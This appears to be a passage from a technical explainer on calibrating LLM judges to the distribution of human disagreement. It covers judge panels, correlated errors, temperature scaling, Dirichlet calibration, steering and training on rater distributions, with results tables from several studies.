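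Raising the temperature makes rare valid answers more likely, but it does the same for invalid answers, which are far more numerous. In a test where the model had to name a random U.S. state, invalid answers took up much of the probability before the valid ones became equally likely. A filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step, combined with a suitable temperature, produced full variety and no invalid answers. This worked because the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, even though it gave most of them too little probability.

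A judge that replies only A or B is more like the state example than like a story, because an evaluator can ignore every token except those two. The only remaining problem is the shape of the judge's distribution, or how it splits probability between A and B. But shape calibration is the wrong goal for a judge because it treats all valid answers as equally good. A model perfectly calibrated in this sense would answer A half the time on both a 60-to-40 item and a 90-to-10 item.

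The argument is more relevant to written explanations, where a model makes many choices before reaching a verdict. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, if token probabilities fall off geometrically and nearly all outputs must be valid, each step with several valid options at least halves the diversity. Ten such steps would leave at most about one thousandth of the possible diversity. Their experiments tested text generation, not judging, but the result suggests why a judge might rarely write an explanation that leads to B, even a reasonable one.

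### What 32 judges add

A panel takes one verdict from each of several models instead of running one model repeatedly. If every model is nearly certain but 60 percent of them choose A, the panel's split matches the raters'. This match isn't guaranteed, because the split depends on which models the evaluator includes. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous too often to represent people's views on language inference.

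Li and colleagues tested a larger panel of 32 models on 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks. Each model gave one label per item at temperature 0. The researchers then asked how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human shares as accurately as the panel did. If $h_i$ is the share of people who choose label $i$, a sample of $m$ human labels has an expected squared error of

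$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\sum_i h_i^2\right).$$

For the running item, this is $0.48/m$. A panel that unanimously answers A has a squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, so it is worth $0.48/0.32 = 1.5$ human labels, however many members it has. A unanimous panel for B would be worth only 0.67 of a label.

The table gives the equivalent number of human labels for panels of different sizes. The rows for one and five judges follow from the paper's published results and its formula for the average panel, and the last row is a projection.

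| Number of judges | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

A panel's average squared error is $c + (\omega - c)/m$, where $\omega$ is the average error of a single judge, $c$ is the part all judges share, and $m$ is now the number of judges. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With 32 judges, the shared part makes up about 94 to 96 percent of the error, so doubling the panel would add the equivalent of only 0.04 to 0.12 human labels. This projection assumes the new judges resemble the existing ones.

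The models' errors suggest that they tend to pick the most popular label. On the two tasks with three labels, MNLI and SNLI, their errors were more concentrated in one direction than those of random human votes. An artificial judge that always gave the human majority's label had 77 percent of the models' average excess concentration on MNLI and 99 percent on SNLI. On 1,000 online comments with at least 50 toxicity ratings each, a different panel of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 human labels.

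Li and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options for one judge at a time. This changed some of the judge's labels, but in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors stayed more correlated with the other judges' errors than if its labels had changed at random equally often. Shuffling the options therefore added less new information than one would expect from the number of changed labels.

Choosing the members carefully helped more. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges whose errors were less similar. The new panels were slightly more accurate and came closer to the human shares in all eight cases, although the replacements were individually less accurate. But more varied errors don't guarantee a better estimate. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge panel whose estimate moves further from an even human split as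 its errors become more varied. An evaluator therefore needs human votes to choose the members.

One judge that estimates the share of people choosing each label may do as well as a large panel that votes. Lail asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict the annotators' distribution on all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Its average total variation distance from the human shares was about 0.24, roughly the error expected from three randomly chosen human labels. This is only a rough comparison with Li and colleagues' results, because the models, items and error measures differ. Still, it suggests that asking each judge only for a verdict discards some of the information the judge could give.

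Panels are more useful for finding contested items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed much more with one another on texts that divided human coders, and each model agreed much less with people on those texts. Kohli likewise found that a split panel is a sign of a contested item. An evaluator could send items that split the panel to human raters, even if the panel's vote is a poor estimate of theirs.

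### Do judges make the same mistakes?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make errors on the same items. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench, the average correlation between two judges' errors was $\rho = 0.206$. The effective number of independent judges is then

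$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Counting correlated verdicts as independent can create false confidence. In one category of comparisons, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 pairs and counted all 1,000 verdicts as independent votes. In 28 percent of the draws, this produced a statistically significant winner, but counting each pair once did not.

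Hossain and colleagues counted errors against one trusted label per pair, so their figure of 3.5 judges does not measure how well the panel represents people. Suppose ten people are drawn at random from a population that agrees on half the items in a set and splits 60 to 40 on the rest. If the majority label is treated as correct, all their "errors" fall on the contested half. Even if the ten vote independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole set, and the formula counts them as 3.1 judges. Contested items alone could therefore produce a correlation like the one in the main panel. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their panel with random human votes on the same items.

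However, difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the strongest models' errors are correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation among frontier judges was almost unchanged after adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3 percent compared with 91.5 percent.

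Hossain and colleagues also tested whether preference tuning makes judges' errors more alike. They trained small add-ons for three open models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This counts against the idea that any additional tuning makes judges err together. But the three models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how their original training affected the correlation.

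### Criteria that people can check

How much a panel helps also depends on what it is judging. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested came much closer to people on task quality, the checkable criterion, than on linguistic acceptability. On hallucinations, which the paper also treats as subjective, the correlation between models and people was only 66 percent of the correlation among people.

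Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of one to five judges and compared the result with the mean of two human raters. As a benchmark, they compared a third rater with the same mean. The paper gives angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle is the correlation. The last column estimates how well the average of five people would do, using the correlation between individual raters.

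| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Two judges were enough to outperform one person on task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues project that no number of these judges would match one person on the other two criteria, though the projected gaps are small and rest on panels of at most five. Comparing a panel with a single person favors the panel, because averaging reduces random errors. Five judges do worse than five people on every criterion, by 0.10 on task quality and by 0.22 to 0.24 on the other two.

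The contrast fits the idea that LLM judges share a view of subjective quality that differs from people's, but the study has only one checkable criterion. The scores are also averages, which can't show how people's opinions are split.

### More runs, more models or more people

A panel of judges run at temperature 0 can agree unanimously even when each judge gives substantial probability to another answer. If ten judges each give A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent, greedy decoding makes all ten answer A. Sampling once from each judge would give about six A verdicts and four B verdicts, and averaging their probabilities would give 60 percent for A. The panel studies by Kohli and by Li and colleagues recorded only greedy verdicts, so their results don't rule out that the models' probabilities still reflect some human disagreement.

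To test whether repeated sampling helps, an evaluator could run one judge about 50 times on each of a few hundred items that have many human votes, sampling a new explanation each time. If the share of verdicts for A rises with the share of people who prefer A, sampling can recover information lost in greedy decoding. If the judge picks A nearly every time, whether people split 55 to 45 or 90 to 10, more runs of the same prompt won't help.

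When LLM judges lean the same way, a few human votes help more than many extra models. On all three ChaosNLI tasks, labels from five randomly chosen people should estimate the share of people who would choose each answer more accurately than an unlimited panel of judges like the 32 that Li and colleagues tested.

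## What calibration and retraining can recover

An evaluator who has human votes can use them to correct a judge's probabilities as well as to check its verdicts. How much the correction helps depends on the judge's error. On the running item, a judge that gives A a probability of 98 percent agrees with the majority but is too confident, while a judge that gives A 5 percent is wrong about which answer the majority prefers. The simplest kind of calibration can fix only overconfidence, so applying it can help show which error a judge makes.

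### One temperature for every item

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced to correct overconfident networks, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. The arithmetic is the same as for a sampling temperature, but here the evaluator chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of human labels. For two answers, the new odds are

$$\frac{q'_A}{q'_B} = \left(\frac{q_A}{q_B}\right)^{1/T}.$$

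Preference tuning with a KL penalty can raise the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. A temperature of $T = 1/\beta$ exactly reverses this if the reference model was evenly split. The first three rows of the table show judges sharpened by tuning with $\beta = 0.1$. In the last row, the judge favors the minority's answer.

| Raters who prefer A | Judge's probability of A | After scaling with $T = 10$ |
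|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 55% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 60% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 60% | 5% | 43% |

Temperature scaling divides the gap between two logits by a positive number. This never changes the gap's sign, so no temperature can put A ahead in the last row. For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

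To test whether tuning sharpened every item by the same power, an evaluator can fit one temperature on some items, apply it to others, and measure the judge's remaining distance from the raters on those. If the sharpening was uniform, that distance should be about as small as sampling error allows. A much larger distance would mean that uniform sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

A smaller distance is weaker evidence in the other direction, because flattening the probabilities also helps a judge that is wrong. In the last row, scaling reduces the total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.17, but an infinite temperature, which gives every answer equal probability, would reduce it to 0.10. The evaluator should therefore also check that the scaled judge does better than equal probabilities.

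### Seven ways to correct a judge

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared several corrections on 14 sets of human ratings from eight datasets. Their main judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They read the probability of each possible rating directly after the prompt, with no written explanation. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the judge and the raters averaged 0.565, out of a maximum of 0.83. Greedy decoding can't account for this distance, because they didn't pick the most likely token.

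Each correction was fitted to human ratings of separate training items. One used the same temperature for every item. Another, parameterized temperature scaling, used a small neural network to choose a temperature for each item from the judge's sorted logits. Neither can change how the judge ranks the answers.

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, developed a more flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, which computes

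$$q' = \mathrm{softmax}(W \ln q + b).$$

The matrix $W$ lets the judge's probability for one rating affect the corrected probability of another, and $b$ raises or lowers each rating's score by a fixed amount. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) notes that temperature scaling is a special case of such matrix methods. Temperature scaling sets $b$ to zero and $W$ to $1/T$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. In the last row of the table above, adding 0.70 to A's score after dividing by 10 would turn 43 percent into the correct 60. A fixed shift like this works if the judge makes the same mistake on many items, such as giving low scores too often.

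The linear mapper from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) uses only the judge's top verdict, which it replaces with the distribution of human ratings that usually goes with that verdict in the training data. As an example of why this might help, the paper reports that LLM judges grading translations mostly used very positive labels, unlike people.

NAPHA, a 2026 method by Steindl and colleagues, sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution and corrects each group with its own small network. It is designed for percentages that a model writes in its response, but Lyu and colleagues applied it to token probabilities, so their results may understate how well it works.

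Their own method, Human-Residual Steering, changes the judge's computation before it produces a rating. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The method adds a correction at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha V a(x).$$

$V$ usually has eight columns, each a learned direction. For item $x$, $a(x)$ sets how far to move along each direction, and $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. A linear formula computes $a(x)$ from the hidden state and the original rating logits. The judge's weights stay fixed, and new items need no human ratings.

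Lyu and colleagues also rebuilt Chen and colleagues' method from its published description and used it to fine-tune the judge. Finally, they calculated an oracle correction for each test item from that item's own human ratings. The oracle shows how much a change at one layer can achieve, though an evaluator couldn't use it in practice.

| Correction | Average Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
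| One temperature | 0.476 |
| A temperature for each item | 0.472 |
| NAPHA, from probabilities | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 |
| Linear mapper | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 |
| Oracle | 0.179 |

A single temperature for all items achieved about 39 percent of the improvement that fine-tuning did. Letting the temperature vary by item added almost nothing, so the problem isn't just that the judge is more overconfident on some items than on others, at least not in a way that can be detected from its logits. The linear mapper did much better than either temperature method, even though it doesn't use the judge's confidence. These results suggest that much of the judge's error comes from putting probability on the wrong ratings.

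This inference rests on which corrections work, and it depends partly on the choice of measure. Lyu and colleagues chose the temperature to minimize squared error, not Jensen-Shannon distance. On DynaSent, a set of sentences with sentiment labels, temperature scaling reduced the squared error but increased the Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.342 to 0.360.

### Where one temperature is enough

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

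| Ratings | No correction | One temperature | Dirichlet | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Scruples | 0.683 | 0.517 | 0.375 | 0.348 | 0.343 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.519 |

On ChaosNLI, scaling with one temperature achieved about four fifths of the improvement from fine-tuning. We can check whether the scaled probabilities still contain information by comparing them with equal shares for every answer. Lyu and colleagues also report the squared error against individual votes, summed over the possible answers. With $K$ answers, equal shares score $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.667 for the three labels of ChaosNLI. The raw judge scored 0.769 and the scaled judge scored 0.570. The raw judge's probabilities therefore did contain information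 about how people label these items, but the judge was so overconfident that they scored worse than equal shares.

Scruples contains people's ethical judgments of real-life anecdotes, with five possible verdicts. Giving each verdict equal probability would score 0.800, where lower is better. Temperature scaling improved the judge's score from 1.415 to 0.794, so the best single temperature did little more than flatten the judge's probabilities. Dirichlet calibration, which can also move probability from one verdict to another, reached 0.593. The judge therefore needed to shift probability to other verdicts as well as become less confident.

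The consistency ratings in SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5, show a simpler mistake. About 85 percent of the ratings are 5. If every rater gave a summary a 5, a judge at a distance of 0.77 from the raters would be giving that score a probability of only about 0.05. In the same case, a judge that gave all five scores equal probability would be at a distance of 0.65, close to the 0.622 that temperature scaling reached.

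Dirichlet calibration fixes most of this error, but an evaluator could fix much of it without looking at the summaries. A judge that always gave 5 a probability of 0.85 would be about 0.23 away from raters who all chose 5. A method can therefore greatly reduce the average distance by learning how people usually use the scale, even if it can't recognize which summaries divide them. Steering did add information about individual items, since it raised the average rank correlation with people's mean scores from 0.449 to 0.579 across the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings. But a correlation with mean scores doesn't show whether the judge predicts disagreement.

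### How close could a judge get?

Most of these benchmarks have only about three raters per item. If three people vote on the running item, where the population splits 60 to 40, a judge that reports exactly that split will be at an average Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.20 from their votes. With 100 raters, the average falls to about 0.03.

The oracle's 0.179 is therefore not a realistic goal for most of the benchmarks. The oracle has access to the same votes used to score it, so it can match their random variation, which no method can predict for new items. This variation accounts for some of the gap between the oracle and fine-tuning's 0.338, so the full gap overstates the fine-tuned judge's error in predicting people's opinions. On ChaosNLI, where each test item has 100 raters, sampling error is much smaller, yet fine-tuning still left a distance of 0.184.

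The ranking of the methods is better established than the size of the remaining error. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Across all four judges, steering beat the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though they chose that correction for each benchmark after seeing the test results. All four models are small by current standards, so the proportions of overconfidence and misplaced opinion may differ in larger ones.

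### Corrections that don't transfer

If a judge's main fault were that tuning had sharpened all its answers, a correction learned on one task should work on another. Lyu and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks with five-point scales. They scored judges with the ranked probability score, where lower is better. It compares cumulative probabilities with each rating, and so penalizes a judge more for being further off on the scale. The in-domain score for temperature scaling below is an average of the paper's results for each benchmark.

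| Correction | Trained on another benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| One temperature | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.786 | 0.450 |

The temperature transferred almost perfectly between benchmarks, while the more powerful corrections lost much of their advantage. Steering taken from another benchmark did slightly worse than a single temperature. The judge's overconfidence therefore seems similar across these tasks, while its mistakes about where opinion lies seem specific to each one. Lyu and colleagues describe the transfer experiment as preliminary, and several of the benchmarks use the same summaries, rated on different criteria.

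### Emotion labels from newer models

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, with newer models and another kind of judgment. The researchers asked four models to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three to five people had labeled each comment. The researchers estimated each model's distribution of labels from 40 responses per comment at four sampling temperatures.

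They compared temperature scaling with two corrections that treat each emotion separately. Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for that emotion. Isotonic regression learns a never-decreasing curve that converts the model's share into a human share. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, so its values aren't comparable with the distances above.

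| Model | No correction | One temperature | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Temperature scaling reduced the divergence by only 1 to 4 percent. Isotonic regression reduced it by 12 to 14 percent for three of the models. Those three all chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. Qwen3-8B had a more balanced profile, and both emotion-by-emotion corrections made it worse.

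The models also did much worse on some emotions than others. Their shares for gratitude tracked people's shares across comments (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.76), but their shares for realization barely did (0.05 to 0.18). Inoshita and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary, because people often express gratitude with words like "thanks", while other emotions depend on context. Changing the temperature can't supply that context.

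However, the experiment may understate how well temperature scaling works. If the researchers applied it to the sampled shares, an emotion that never appeared in the 40 responses would have stayed at zero at any temperature. Many emotions that one annotator in five chose could have been missing for that reason.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model that its developers had trained on this dataset, had a divergence of only 0.299. Its entropy also followed human disagreement more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the four LLMs. If the sample included comments from its training data, that could explain part of its lead. Still, the gap supports the finding that a judge needs training on the task to learn how people's opinions are distributed.

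### Why majority labels are the wrong target

The temperature in these experiments came from people's full distributions. Calibration more often uses majority labels, and a judge then counts as calibrated if its top verdict matches the majority label 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

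$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a judge reports 60 percent for A on 100 items like the running example, exactly matching the share of raters who chose A. Because A is the majority label on every item, the judge's accuracy against that label is 100 percent and its calibration error is 0.40. To be perfectly calibrated in this sense, the judge would have to report 100 percent for A on every item, which is verdict collapse.

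In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the problem on real data. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. For comparison, they scored an ideal classifier that reports the exact share of the 100 raters who chose each label.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Exact human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority label | 74% | 74% | 100% |
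| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Total variation distance from raters | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The classifier that matched people exactly scored worst of the three on the usual measure of calibration. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the raters' votes. It led to fewer very large errors but also fewer items on which the model was almost exactly right, a tradeoff that the average distance doesn't show. To estimate what is achievable, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item. These samples were much closer to the full vote than either version of RoBERTa was.

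Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to human distributions, testing both on new items. This single-author preprint covers nine cases: three image classifiers, and three small language models, each on two parts of ChaosNLI. The temperature fitted to human distributions was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. It also always gave a lower squared error, by only 0.002 to 0.003 for images, on which people seldom disagree, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for language inference.

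The positive difference in all nine cases is unsurprising, because one of the two temperatures was chosen to minimize the same error that the test measured. The size of the difference is more informative, but hard labels may not explain all of it. The temperature for human distributions came from ChaosNLI itself, whose items were selected for disagreement, while the other came from a separate set with single labels. If that set was easier, its best temperature would be lower whatever kind of labels it had. The largest language model had 340 million parameters, and Dogah makes no claim about models at the scale of current judges.

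### Training on the raters' shares

Chen and colleagues trained judges directly on human distributions. If $p$ is the raters' distribution, $q$ the judge's and $r$ the majority label, their basic loss for an item is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q, r),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy on the majority label, included to make training more stable. The loss is lowest at $q = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$. With their preferred $\alpha$ of 0.8, the best prediction for the running item is therefore $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68$, not 0.60. Even a small weight on the majority label pulls the judge toward certainty.

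A few votes give only a rough estimate of opinion, so the judge was also trained on altered versions of the human distribution $p$. At each step, a search finds the distribution within a set distance of $p$ that gives the highest loss, and the judge learns from that one. This should keep it from overfitting to a small sample of votes.

The table gives the average KL divergence from people's ratings for Qwen2.5-7B, with its accuracy against the majority label in brackets.

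| Dataset | No training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 (83.1%) | 0.72 (92.6%) | 0.31 (93.0%) |
| MNLI | 1.77 (83.5%) | 0.74 (89.2%) | 0.23 (89.0%) |
| SummEval | 4.94 (22.7%) | 0.74 (45.8%) | 0.52 (46.6%) |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 (62.0%) | 0.83 (63.0%) | 0.68 (63.6%) |

Training the judge on the distribution of human answers brought its predictions closer to people's on every dataset and hardly changed its accuracy. An evaluator can therefore predict both the majority answer and how people split.

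Training on majority labels also removed most of the original divergence, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that these labels cause near-certainty. But KL divergence is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. On the running item, it is 0.97 for a judge that gives B a probability of 0.017 and 2.09 for one that gives B 0.001. Majority labels from many similar items can teach a judge to avoid such extremes. On MT-Bench, the divergence fell by three quarters while accuracy rose by only one percentage point, which suggests that the untrained judge's main problem there was overconfidence. On SummEval, accuracy doubled, so the judge must also have learned which scores people give.

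Removing the KL term raised the divergence on MNLI from 0.23 to 0.78. Removing the majority-label term made no difference on MNLI and raised the divergence on SummEval only from 0.52 to 0.54. The search for difficult distributions helped more on SummEval, where removing it raised the divergence from 0.52 to 0.64.

The human distributions in this study are uneven in quality. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one vote. SummEval includes ratings from crowd workers as well as experts. Lyu and colleagues excluded the crowd ratings from their study because they were almost uncorrelated with the experts' ratings and were identical copies in about half of the records. If Chen and colleagues trained on both sets of ratings, some of the disagreement their judge learned may be an artifact.

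### Ignorance and disagreement

Lail proposes a way to tell whether a judge's 60-to-40 prediction reflects disagreement among people or the judge's own ignorance. The method combines the prediction with any human labels already available. If the judge predicts the distribution $\hat{q}$, and $n$ people have given labels with counts $c$, the combined estimate is

$$m = \frac{\lambda \hat{q} + c}{\lambda + n}.$$

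The weight $\lambda$ is the number of human labels the prediction is worth. A regression estimates $\lambda$ from features of the item and from labels on other items.

Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and the judge predicts 60 to 40 for two items. One has no human labels, and the other has 60 votes for A and 40 for B. The estimate is $(0.6, 0.4)$ for both, so they have the same entropy. But one more vote for B would lower A's estimated share from 60 to 50 percent on the item without labels, and only to 59.4 percent on the other. Entropy measures the total uncertainty about the next person's vote. Lail splits this total into the expected disagreement among people and the uncertainty about their distribution, which more labels would reduce.

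Lail tested this with gpt-5.6-terra on the weighted dice, where the true probabilities are known. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the spread and -0.12 with the error. The model's stated confidence was no substitute, because it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description of a die gave no information and 0.4 when it gave a little, although the errors were nearly the same.

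In a second test, Lail simulated an evaluator who can send a tenth of the ChaosNLI items to human raters. Choosing the items with the most estimated ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing those with the highest entropy, which selects contested items even when they already have many labels. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, because the regression gave nearly the same weight to the judge's prediction on every item. The ChaosNLI test therefore supports counting existing labels, but not yet the more elaborate estimate of ignorance.

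### Whose ratings, and how many

Every correction that shifts a judge's probabilities between answers needs several human ratings per item, on the same kind of task. Simple methods can work with a small number of items. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks where Lyu and colleagues tried it, although they used further labeled items to choose settings. At three ratings per item, training would take about 300 ratings. Fine-tuning benefited more from extra data, and with 1,000 items from DynaSent it scored 0.451, compared with 0.491 for Dirichlet calibration.

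Access to the model also limits which method can be used. Steering requires the judge's hidden states and the ability to train through its layers, which rules out models available only through an API. Dirichlet calibration requires the judge's probabilities, and the linear mapper requires only its verdicts.

A judge corrected by steering can make estimates from later human ratings more precise. On two HelpSteer benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues estimated population-level statistics by combining judge predictions with human ratings for 10 percent of the items. The corrected judge improved precision as much as adding 38 to 39 percent more human ratings would have. The uncorrected judge helped little or made the estimates less precise.

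The ratings also have to come from the people whose preferences the judge is meant to predict. In *Judging with Confidence*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that a reliable judge should model the preferences of a defined target population. In the earlier version of the running item, 30 percent of the experts and 90 percent of the other raters preferred A. A judge trained only on the experts' votes should report 30 percent, which would be well calibrated for the experts but 60 points too low for the other raters.

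Even a judge that correctly reports 60 percent doesn't identify who prefers B, so it can't answer as the experts would. To meet the steerable aim, an evaluator would need separate ratings from each group and a judge that takes the group as an input. The Overton aim requires the reasons for B, which a distribution doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation their trained judges write supports one sampled verdict, not the whole distribution.
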